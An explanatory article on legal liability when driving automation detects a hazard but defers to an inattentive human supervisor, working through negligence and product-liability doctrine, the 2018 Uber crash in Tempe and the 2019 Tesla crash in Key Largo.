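# Who is responsible when an AI system foresees harm but is designed to defer to a human

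## How a machine can detect danger and leave the decision to a person

Many automated systems can detect a danger, but their designers have left some or all of the response to a person. A car's software tracks an obstacle and leaves the braking to the driver, for example, and hospital software flags a risky prescription and leaves the order to the doctor. Such a machine is a deferring system, and the person is its supervisor. The company that designs and sells the system is the maker, and the organisation that uses it (a test fleet, a hospital, an employer) is the deployer. When the supervisor is inattentive and somebody gets hurt, a court may have to decide which of the three pays, and occasionally whether one of them committed a crime.

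In an invented case, Dana is on her way home in a car that is steering for her and holding its speed at 60 km/h. According to the owner's manual, she must watch the road throughout. Ahead, a man has stopped his van in the lane and is loading boxes into the back. The car's sensors register something 83 metres away, which is five seconds at that speed. Two seconds later, with 50 metres left, the software calculates that the car will hit it. The maker has not given the software authority to brake hard or programmed it to sound a warning chime. Dana is looking down, feeling around for her glasses, and the car hits the man at 60 km/h.

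A car braking hard from that speed needs roughly 20 metres to stop, so full braking at the moment of the prediction would have left 30 metres to spare. A chime at the same moment would have given Dana about 1.8 seconds to look up and reach the pedal. The system worked as its designers intended, but Dana did not do the part they had left to her. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 in broadly this way.

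The case has four steps: detection, prediction of harm, limited authority, and handover to an inattentive person. People made choices at each step, so responsibility may attach at each. Detection depends on the sensors the maker bought and on whether the owner or deployer kept them clean. Prediction depends on the confidence threshold engineers set for treating a shape as a threat. Limited authority is a rule about how the software may respond to its prediction, whether by doing nothing, sounding a chime, braking gently or stopping fully. The maker normally writes the rule, though a deployer may change it, as when a test fleet switches off a braking function. Handover assumes that someone is ready to take over. Dana accepted that job when she turned the system on, but the maker could have fitted driver monitoring, meaning sensors and software that check whether the driver is attentive. In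 a commercial fleet, the employer also decides how many hours a person spends watching. The steps depend on one another, since a maker that withholds the authority to brake is relying on the handover to prevent harm.

### Three meanings of "foresee"

The claim that Dana's car foresaw the crash and did nothing can mean several things, only some of which are true.

A car registers an object when it turns a sensor reading into a list entry that records the object's presence, size and speed. On an ordinary street, it constantly registers parked cars and lamp posts that it then passes safely. To predict a collision, the car must also project its own path and the object's path forward and estimate whether they will meet. Dana's car had registered the object at 83 metres but predicted a collision only at 50.

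Legal foreseeability concerns what people and companies could have anticipated, often years before the harm. Zipursky (2009) finds that American negligence law uses foreseeability to decide whether a defendant owed anyone a duty of care, whether the defendant was careless, and whether the harm was closely enough connected to the carelessness for liability. A carmaker can lose on foreseeability even if its car detected nothing, because the company should have expected vans to stop in the road.

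Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how generally one describes it. Any engineer could have foreseen that some driver would look away while the car approached something stationary, though not that Dana would drop her glasses near that van. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, explains that a jury need not find the exact course of events foreseeable if the harm came from the general type of risk that a reasonable person would have guarded against. She wants courts to keep the description general in AI cases, since otherwise companies could escape liability by pointing out how unusual each accident was. American courts have room to do this because the Restatement, an influential summary of tort law, leaves the matter to "judgment and common sense".

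An AI system cannot be a defendant, because it is not a legal person. The European Parliament suggested a form of "electronic personality" for robots in 2017 but dropped the idea in 2020. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, thinks dropping it was right, and that talk of autonomous machines hides the human conduct behind the harm. She argues that AI systems mediate harm that people cause, and that the difficulty is that so many people contribute to it. Legislators and lawyers have mostly taken a similar view. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", but may still contest causation and foreseeability or point to the fault of others. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group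 of lawyers who set out how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on the subject in July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce considers it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

So the machine's "foresight" matters as evidence about people. The log from Dana's car proves that the van was detectable, which rules out the argument that no car could have detected it in time. The collision predictor itself is evidence that its designers had collisions in mind when they wrote it. The log proves little about Dana, since nobody passed the information on to her. Even as evidence against the maker, it needs careful handling. A prediction made 50 metres before the crash looks damning after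 a man has died, but a jury would also want to know how often the same software had made the same prediction when the road was clear.

### Driver assistance and conditional automation

How much the person has to do depends on the kind of automation. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineers' association SAE International, sets out the usual scale, which has six levels.

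| Level and SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who steps in when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | The person, when asked |
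| 4, high driving automation | System, in set conditions | System | System |
| 5, full driving automation | System, everywhere | System | System |

SAE uses the term "driver assistance" only for Level 1, but in everyday speech it also covers Level 2. From here on, it refers to Level 2 systems, such as the one in Dana's car.

At Level 2 the driver must watch the road the whole time because, according to SAE International, there are events the system cannot recognise or respond to. This allocation of roles assumes that the driver will notice what the system misses, so it doesn't address Dana's case, in which the car detected the van and she did not.

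The levels describe the role each party has by design, whatever anyone actually does. A driver who neglects the road "still has the role of driver", in SAE's words. But SAE calls its levels "technical rather than legal", and a jury may divide the blame differently in Dana's case. The maker sets the level of its own system and defines its proper use. A company that sells a Level 2 system has therefore given its customer the job of constant watching, whether or not people can do that job for long beside a machine that seldom errs. Psychologists call a decline in watchfulness under these conditions automation complacency.

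In conditional automation, or Level 3, the system does all the driving within set conditions, and the person need not supervise it. SAE gives the example of a feature that drives in a motorway traffic jam, reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, and issues a takeover request, a signal telling the person to take control. The system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. Had Dana been in such a car, inside its permitted conditions, she could have looked for her glasses until the signal came without neglecting her role. SAE would still have expected her to notice some evident failures without a request, such as a broken suspension part. If a request goes unanswered for long, some cars take a last-resort measure such as stopping in the lane.

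Marchant and Bazzi wrote in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020) that no American consumer could buy a Level 3 car. They expected a car's level of automation to matter a great deal in court, because a Level 3 crash leaves open whether the vehicle or the operator is responsible, while at Levels 4 and 5 attention moves to the vehicle alone. China's industry ministry has since approved its first two Level 3 models, in December 2025, for pilot use in parts of Beijing and Chongqing (Wu, 2026, *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任*). General Motors plans to put an "eyes-off" system in the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and then in its large petrol SUVs and pickups (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

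The SAE scale leaves out automatic emergency braking, which brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision, because it steps in only for a moment and does not take over the driving. The scale also leaves out simple warnings. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a car's level whether it will stop for a van. One Level 2 car may have strong emergency braking, while another, like Dana's, may have none that works in the situation.

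A maker might withhold a warning or intervention for several reasons. One is the risk of a false alarm, when the system responds though there is no real danger. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may cause the rear-end crash it was meant to prevent. Another is imperfect perception, since the software may not reliably distinguish a van from a shadow. Designers also want people to stay in charge of their machines, and at Level 2 the system must release control as soon as the driver asks. These reasons are respectable, but they don't all apply equally to interventions and warnings. The danger of braking for a plastic bag is a reason not to brake, but a much weaker reason not to sound a chime.

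### The legal tools

The man's lawyers would begin with negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. They must show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, breached it by failing to act as a reasonable person would have, and caused his injury through that breach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2019), the plaintiff must prove both that the injury would not have happened but for the breach (factual cause) and that the defendant proximately caused it. Proximate cause requires that the harm be a foreseeable enough result of the conduct.

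The case against Dana is straightforward. Drivers owe care to people in the road, she looked away for several seconds, and a glance up would have saved him. Each element is harder to prove against the maker. To assess breach, judges and scholars often use a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, in a case about a barge that came loose and sank. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* reprints his three variables, the probability of the accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of precautions (B). A defendant is careless if B < P × L, that is, if the burden of the precaution is less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The parts and wiring for a chime cost very little. Its main burden is the annoyance and distraction of false alarms.

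Factual cause could weaken the man's claim that the car should have sounded a chime without affecting his claim that it should have braked by itself. Suppose an expert testifies that a driver in Dana's position needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand and brake. A chime at 50 metres would then have come too late to prevent the collision, but it would have cut the impact speed to about 46 km/h. The lawyers would have to argue about how much less severe his injuries would have been at that speed.

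On proximate cause, the maker will argue, as it would in nearly every case of this kind, that Dana's inattention was a superseding cause, which is a later act so independent or unforeseeable that it relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. According to Freshfields, the UK taskforce illustrates this with a knife maker, who must know that somebody may misuse a knife but is generally not liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. The comparison fits Dana poorly, because she did not decide to hurt anyone, and emergency braking exists to guard against a driver's lapse of attention. Still, some jurors will find it decisive that the maker told her to watch.

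The other route is product liability, where the focus moves from how the company behaved to what it sold. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, list what the injured person must show: harm, a defective technology, and a causal link between them. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the design, such as one badly soldered sensor. A design defect is in the plan itself, so that every car off the line shares it, and this is the claim that fits a car built to defer. Courts judge it chiefly by two tests. The consumer-expectations test compares the product with what ordinary users would reasonably expect of it. Would a buyer whose dashboard draws a picture of the van ahead expect the car to drive into it? Under the alternative-design test the lawyers instead put forward a safer design that the maker could have used, and the court weighs its costs against the danger it would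 have removed. (Sartor and colleagues mention the state of the art as a further yardstick.)

Marchant and Bazzi warn that after almost any crash involving a highly automated car, someone can argue that the car should have detected the danger and avoided it, because its sensors outperform human eyes. When a system detects danger but defers to a person, its log records the detection, so the dispute narrows to what the car should have done next.

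A maker may also be liable for failure to warn, which means selling a product without adequate instructions or warnings about its dangers. Here, that covers what the company told Dana about the system's limits, in the manual or on the screen. The missing chime is a failure to warn in the everyday sense, but legally it fits more naturally under design.

If both Dana and the maker are at fault, most American states divide responsibility by percentage, a rule called comparative fault. Suppose a jury sets the man's loss at $1 million and puts 60 per cent on Dana and 40 per cent on the maker. Their shares are then $600,000 and $400,000, although in some places he could collect the whole sum from either. His own carelessness counts too, so he might recover less for stopping a van in a live lane. California's basic rule, restated in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the state's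 AI defence law, makes people liable for failing to use ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on himself.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless. It has limits, at least for products, because the injured person still has to prove a defect, and weighing a design against a safer alternative is very similar to the Hand calculation. In England, by the taskforce's reading, the strict regime for defective products applies to AI mainly when the AI is part of a physical thing, so it covers a car but probably not a chatbot.

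All of this is civil law, in which the injured person sues, proves the case on the balance of probabilities, and receives money. In a criminal case the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and seeks punishment. The state must generally show more than an ordinary lapse, for example that Dana consciously ignored a serious risk. One crash can lead to both kinds of case, and different parties may be held responsible in each. For example, a company can pay damages in a civil settlement while a prosecutor charges the person who was in the seat.

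People who agree on the facts of Dana's crash may still disagree about who should bear the loss. Some hold the supervisor responsible, because she took on the job of watching and did not do it. Others hold the maker responsible, because it relied on human attention for safety when it had every reason to expect that attention to fail. A third group wants a statute to set in advance when responsibility passes from person to machine. The draft Chinese traffic law that Wu describes would do this by making manufacturers and importers responsible for violations committed while automated driving is on. A fourth group wants the injured man paid first, whoever was at fault, and would leave the companies and their insurers to settle afterward how to divide the cost.

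## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Shortly before ten on the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. Experimental software from Uber's self-driving division was driving the car, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to supervise it. Uber had both made and deployed the driving system. It wrote the rules for when the software could brake, and it hired, trained and scheduled the person who was supposed to brake when the software didn't.

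The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. NTSB staff had the car's data and video of Vasquez. The report describes Uber's aim as Level 4, a car that would drive set routes with nobody watching. During testing, however, somebody had to watch the whole time, so in practice Vasquez had the same job as Dana in her Level 2 car.

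### The last six seconds

The Volvo was in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the limit. Herzberg was walking from the central median, on the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. The car's radar first detected her when she was about 107 metres away. From then on, the software kept changing its classification of her, mostly using data from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

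| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
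| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The changing labels mattered because the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a likely goal based on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of continuing along the lane. An unknown object got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and began again as if the object had just appeared. It therefore never used the full sequence of Herzberg's positions, which would have shown her walking steadily from left to right into the car's path.

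Uber's automated driving system could have predicted a midblock crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalkers. Yet Uber's training course prepared operators for them, using motorised dummies on a closed track, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. So the company foresaw, in the legal sense, that people would cross in the middle of the block.

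The car registered an object 5.6 seconds before impact but did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before, so it would be wrong to claim that it "knew" for nearly six seconds that it was going to hit Herzberg. At 1.5 seconds, the software's planned path still went around her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later that path no longer worked. The car was slowing slightly for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to her.

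### Action suppression

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software did not brake. Uber had programmed it to use what the company called action suppression, which the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes in detail.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator had a chance to take over during that second, but the software gave no alert when it began.

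After the one-second delay, the software checked again. If braking within its limits could prevent the collision, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Uber did not allow it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

The hold began only when the permitted braking was already too weak to prevent a collision, and during the hold a car at this speed moved nearly 19 metres closer to the hazard. After that, the permitted braking could be enough only if the hazard had moved away or the software had been wrong about it. If a person was really there and still in the way, the rule almost inevitably led to the alert and the gentle slowdown.

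The hold ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

Uber told investigators that it had added the hold because false alarms could have made the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. This concern had some basis. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind, though the NTSB does not say how many of those followed sudden braking. The investigators accepted that a brief hold "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. They objected to combining it with a design that did not brake merely to make a crash less severe, because this left the operator as almost the only protection.

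### How much braking could have achieved

A rough estimate of the rule's effect assumes a steady 40 mph (17.9 m/s), brakes that respond instantly, and a pedestrian who stays where she is. A car at that speed covers about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds, so about that much road remained when the software predicted the collision.

A car's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s², the Volvo needed about 23 metres, slightly too far to avoid hitting her. But the police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road. At full braking, it could have stopped in about 18 metres, some 3 metres short of her. A delay of a fifth of a second in the brakes would have used up that margin.

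The jerk limit was the tighter of the two constraints. If deceleration can grow by only 5 m/s² each second, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car would have reached Herzberg before then. Braking that builds up at this rate slows a car by 2.5*t*² metres per second after *t* seconds. The car would have covered the 21 metres in just under 1.3 seconds and slowed by about 4 m/s, or 9 mph.

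| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate result |
|---|---|
| None | Impact at 40 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits at the time) | Impact at 31 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ (the jerk limit Uber adopted later) | Impact at 18 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | Impact at 10 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | Stops about 3 metres short |

Even under Uber's own limits, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed by about 9 mph and the impact energy by two-fifths. The car was recorded slowing from 43.2 to 39 mph for the coming turn. Adding the extra braking to that slowing gives nearly the same result, an impact at about 30 mph instead of 39. Using the recorded speeds also reduces the margin under full braking to less than 2 metres. This does not prove that Herzberg would have lived, but the rule against braking for mitigation made the impact considerably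 more violent than it had to be, even if a collision was unavoidable.

Still, the failure to predict her path did more harm than the one-second hold. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and allowed for people crossing midblock. The company then ran the Tempe sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software. In the simulation, the software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. A good result was likely because Uber was testing its own fix on the crash that had prompted it, but ordinary braking is ample when it starts 4 seconds before impact.

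### Volvo's own brakes

The Volvo XC90 came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could respond to pedestrians. Uber had them switch off whenever its own software was driving. Meyer (2019), reporting on the case for *Fortune*, repeats an early federal finding that Uber disabled the automated braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final investigation gives different reasons for disabling Volvo's systems. Uber's radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other, and the brake module had no way to prioritize one set of commands over the other.

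Those engineering problems were real but solvable. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority in which circumstances, and resumed testing with Volvo's warning and braking switched on. In the man's lawsuit over Dana's crash, his lawyers would need this sort of evidence for the alternative-design test.

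Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle, to estimate how much difference its emergency braking would have made. The braking came on 1.4 seconds before impact and prevented the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. However, the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph or slightly more. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, produced better evidence by staging the crash on a closed course with a standard 2017 XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

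Losing Volvo's collision warning may have mattered even more. In Volvo's simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds and about 48 metres before impact. Vasquez took about a second to turn the wheel after she looked up. If she had braked hard a second after that warning, the car would have had about 28 metres to stop and would have needed about 21. A chime from Uber's software at the start of the one-second hold would have helped much less, because she looked up on her own only about 0.2 seconds later. A plaintiff who complained only that Uber's hold was silent would therefore have trouble proving factual cause.

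### The operator and the company

Vasquez had a television show, *The Voice*, streaming on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap earlier on the same stretch of road where the crash happened. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She looked down for the last time about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

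She and her lawyers gave different accounts of what she was looking at instead of the road. She told the NTSB that she had been using the tablet through which operators communicated with the driving system, but its records showed no activity. According to TTNews' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*, an Associated Press story, her lawyers later said she was reading a staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

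The NTSB thought an attentive person could have prevented the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg in plain view about 74 metres ahead, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. The investigators estimated an attentive operator's time to notice her and react at 2 to 4 seconds. Those who visited the site at the same hour found it far better lit than it looks in the dashboard video, where Herzberg emerges from darkness only about 2 seconds before the collision. Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019) quotes a prosecutor who also doubted that the video showed events accurately.

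Uber used to send Vasquez and its other operators out in pairs, with one person watching the road and the other recording the system's mistakes on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, after installing a tablet that made recording easier, it gave both jobs to one person. This let Uber run more cars, but the operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no colleague was there to notice a hazard or object if the operator watched television.

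Uber could also have monitored Vasquez through the camera that faced the operator in every car, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Nine lost their jobs and the rest got more training. That record makes it difficult for Uber to treat Vasquez's phone use as a freak event. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, nobody had ever reprimanded her, and she had received an award for her work in the last quarter of 2017.

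Another warning came days before the crash, when Robbie Miller, a manager at Uber, emailed senior executives that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", according to Fortune (2018). He blamed the operators as well as the technology. The division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations had taken on the safety manager's job without any background in safety management.

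The NTSB found that the "probable cause" was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. When Uber arrived, the state required little more than someone able to direct the car if necessary. It did not require companies to apply for permission or explain how they would keep operators alert, and it still had no such requirements twenty months after Herzberg's death.

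According to a critique on the website Visual Expert, this ranking contradicts the NTSB's own analysis, which stresses how badly people perform when they supervise automation. The criticism is partly persuasive, because the investigators called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and it is odd to treat a typical effect as the main cause and the company that failed to plan for it as a contributor. But streaming a show for a whole trip is more than a lapse of attention, and the investigators called her longest look at the console deliberate. In any case, the ranking has no legal standing. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of evidence in civil suits for damages.

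### Who answered for it

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, as Meyer reports, so a jury never had to divide the fault between the company and Vasquez. The settlement did not prevent the state from prosecuting.

Maricopa County, where Herzberg died, had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her office gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). But she recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further.

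In declining to charge Uber, Polk concluded that the state should not bring a criminal case, but she did not find that the company had taken reasonable care. News coverage presented her decision as an acquittal, as in ABC15's headline *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe*, although the same story quotes Polk as having taken the case "for a charging decision only". She made the decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture. Without her reasons, nobody can tell whether she thought Uber had behaved well or merely saw no offence that fitted.

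In September 2020 an Arizona prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Streetsblog's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reports that safety advocates objected because the case left out both her employer and the maker of the car. Their objection resembles Madeleine Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

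The case never went to trial because Vasquez pleaded guilty in July 2023 to a lesser charge, endangerment. Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so her conviction did not require proof that she had caused Herzberg's death. TTNews reports that her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, asked at the hearing for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame. He told the judge that with no second employee in the car, it was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

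## The 2019 Tesla crash in Key Largo and the verdict against Tesla

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida, about 100 miles away, with Autopilot on. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone with American Airlines, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. At a T-junction in Key Largo, the car ran a stop sign at 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

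Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Uber had employed the person who was supposed to watch its car, but Tesla had only sold McGee his, so there was no separate deployer to blame. Autopilot was a driver assistance system with two parts. Autosteer kept the car in its lane, and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held a set speed and slowed for vehicles ahead. The Model S also had a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

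Much of the public record of the last few seconds before the crash is in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*, which Judge Beth Bloom issued on 26 June 2025, shortly before the trial. Tesla had asked her for summary judgment, meaning a ruling that the evidence was too weak to need a jury, and each side had asked her to exclude the other's experts. In deciding on summary judgment, she had to read disputed evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, so her order mixes facts that both sides accepted with others that a jury might not believe.

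### What the car detected

Card Sound Road, where McGee was driving, has two undivided lanes and almost no lighting, and people often walk or park along it. While he was reaching for the phone, the car detected a stop sign, the stop line, the road's edge, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave no audible warning of any of them and never braked. About 1.65 seconds before impact, when the Tesla was about 46 metres from the Tahoe, Autopilot shut itself off. It showed a visual alert but did not record why it had shut off. If McGee had noticed the alert immediately and braked as hard as possible one second later, he would still have hit the Tahoe at about 47 mph.

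An earlier chime could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Mary Cummings, a specialist in autonomous systems who testified for the plaintiffs, found from the car's video that the car had detected the stop sign 61 metres ahead. When Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, rebuilt the scene for crash tests, he placed the Tahoe about 42 metres beyond the sign. These figures put the car roughly 103 metres from the Tahoe, or 3.7 seconds away, when it detected the sign. Braking at 9 m/s², the full braking rate that the Tempe police calculated for Uber's Volvo, the Tesla needed about 43 metres to stop. A driver who took two seconds to respond to a chime would have stopped about 5 metres short, and one who took two and a half would have hit the Tahoe at about 28 mph. This estimate is rough, but it fits the opinion of Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' crash reconstruction expert, that a prompt warning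 or braking would have prevented the collision or made it much slower.

Although the Tesla detected the stop sign, Bloom's order describes no prediction of a collision like the one Uber's software made in Tempe. The Tesla's collision warning and emergency braking could operate at up to 90 mph, but Tesla said it had designed them for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a stationary one. Moore thought they had probably failed to respond because of the Tahoe's angle, the lighting, visual noise, the Tesla's speed, and a lack of information about lanes and free space. On the evidence in the order, the car detected the Tahoe but did not predict that it would hit it. Key Largo is therefore a weaker example than Tempe of a machine foreseeing harm, but an equally clear example of a maker leaving the response to a person.

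### The accelerator

On this type of road, the cruise control would not go above 45 mph by itself. McGee pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph. Sixty-six seconds before impact, the dashboard showed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The car kept steering.

Both sides agreed that the driver never pressed the accelerator more than 20 per cent of the way down and that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. They disagreed about how much of Autopilot stayed engaged, and especially about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic emergency braking. The dashboard message did not show which side was right, because it was about a different kind of braking, which cruise control uses to keep its distance from other traffic.

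If Tesla was right that McGee had overridden the car's control of its speed and braking, he was driving much like anyone with a foot on the pedal, and the failure to brake was his. The plaintiffs answered that Autopilot was still controlling the car's movement and that its safety functions should also have worked. One gap in their case was that Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently, because the systems depended on one another in ways she found opaque. But the plaintiffs had a September 2016 statement from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that the car's radar would detect anything large, metallic or dense and start braking, whether or not Autopilot was active.

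Bloom left the dispute, which also affected how much the jury could learn from Harrington's tests, for the jury to decide. Harrington had tested 2019 cars from Mercedes-Benz, Subaru and Volvo to show that no car of that year would have prevented the crash. Bloom admitted as evidence the tests he ran at night, at about 60 mph, against the side of a parked vehicle, but excluded those in which a car approached the back of a target in daylight at 25 mph. Harrington had switched off driver assistance in all the test cars, so the night tests fairly reproduced the crash only if McGee had overridden the driver assistance in his Tesla.

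### Twenty-three strikeouts

In 2019 Tesla's driver monitoring checked whether the driver was holding the steering wheel by measuring torque on it. If the driver ignored its reminders, the car gave louder warnings, and after three of these it disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive, which was called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. Moore calculated from the log that McGee had about one strikeout per commute and a warning every 10 miles.

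A strikeout was easy to escape, because shifting into Park counted as ending the drive. McGee frequently pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot on again, after an average of two and a half minutes. On the night of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have led to another strikeout.

The log is the best evidence against Tesla. Research on automation complacency shows that some drivers will stop watching, but Tesla's software had repeatedly recorded that McGee had. Tesla did not retrain him or seriously restrict his use of Autopilot. Moore argued that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash, either because McGee would have had no Autopilot that evening or because he would have driven more carefully to keep it. McGee clearly valued Autopilot, since he used it for at least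 84 per cent of his driving time. Tesla replied that a different rule would have changed the timing of the earlier strikeouts, so nobody could say whether he would have been suspended on 25 April. Bloom called this argument persuasive but thought the jury should weigh it. She also noted that Tesla had since adopted a week-long suspension itself.

Tesla argued that any delay in the car's hands-off warnings was irrelevant because the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds. Bloom thought this supported the plaintiffs, because the system would classify a driver as attentive if he had a hand on the wheel, even if he was looking at the floor. Cummings wanted a camera that monitored the driver's face.

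The plaintiffs also objected to where Tesla let people use Autopilot. The owner's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver, but the car allowed it on Card Sound Road. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for, which engineers call the operational design domain. Tesla did not respond. Its cars could identify the class of road by GPS, and General Motors already limited its Super Cruise system to suitable highways.

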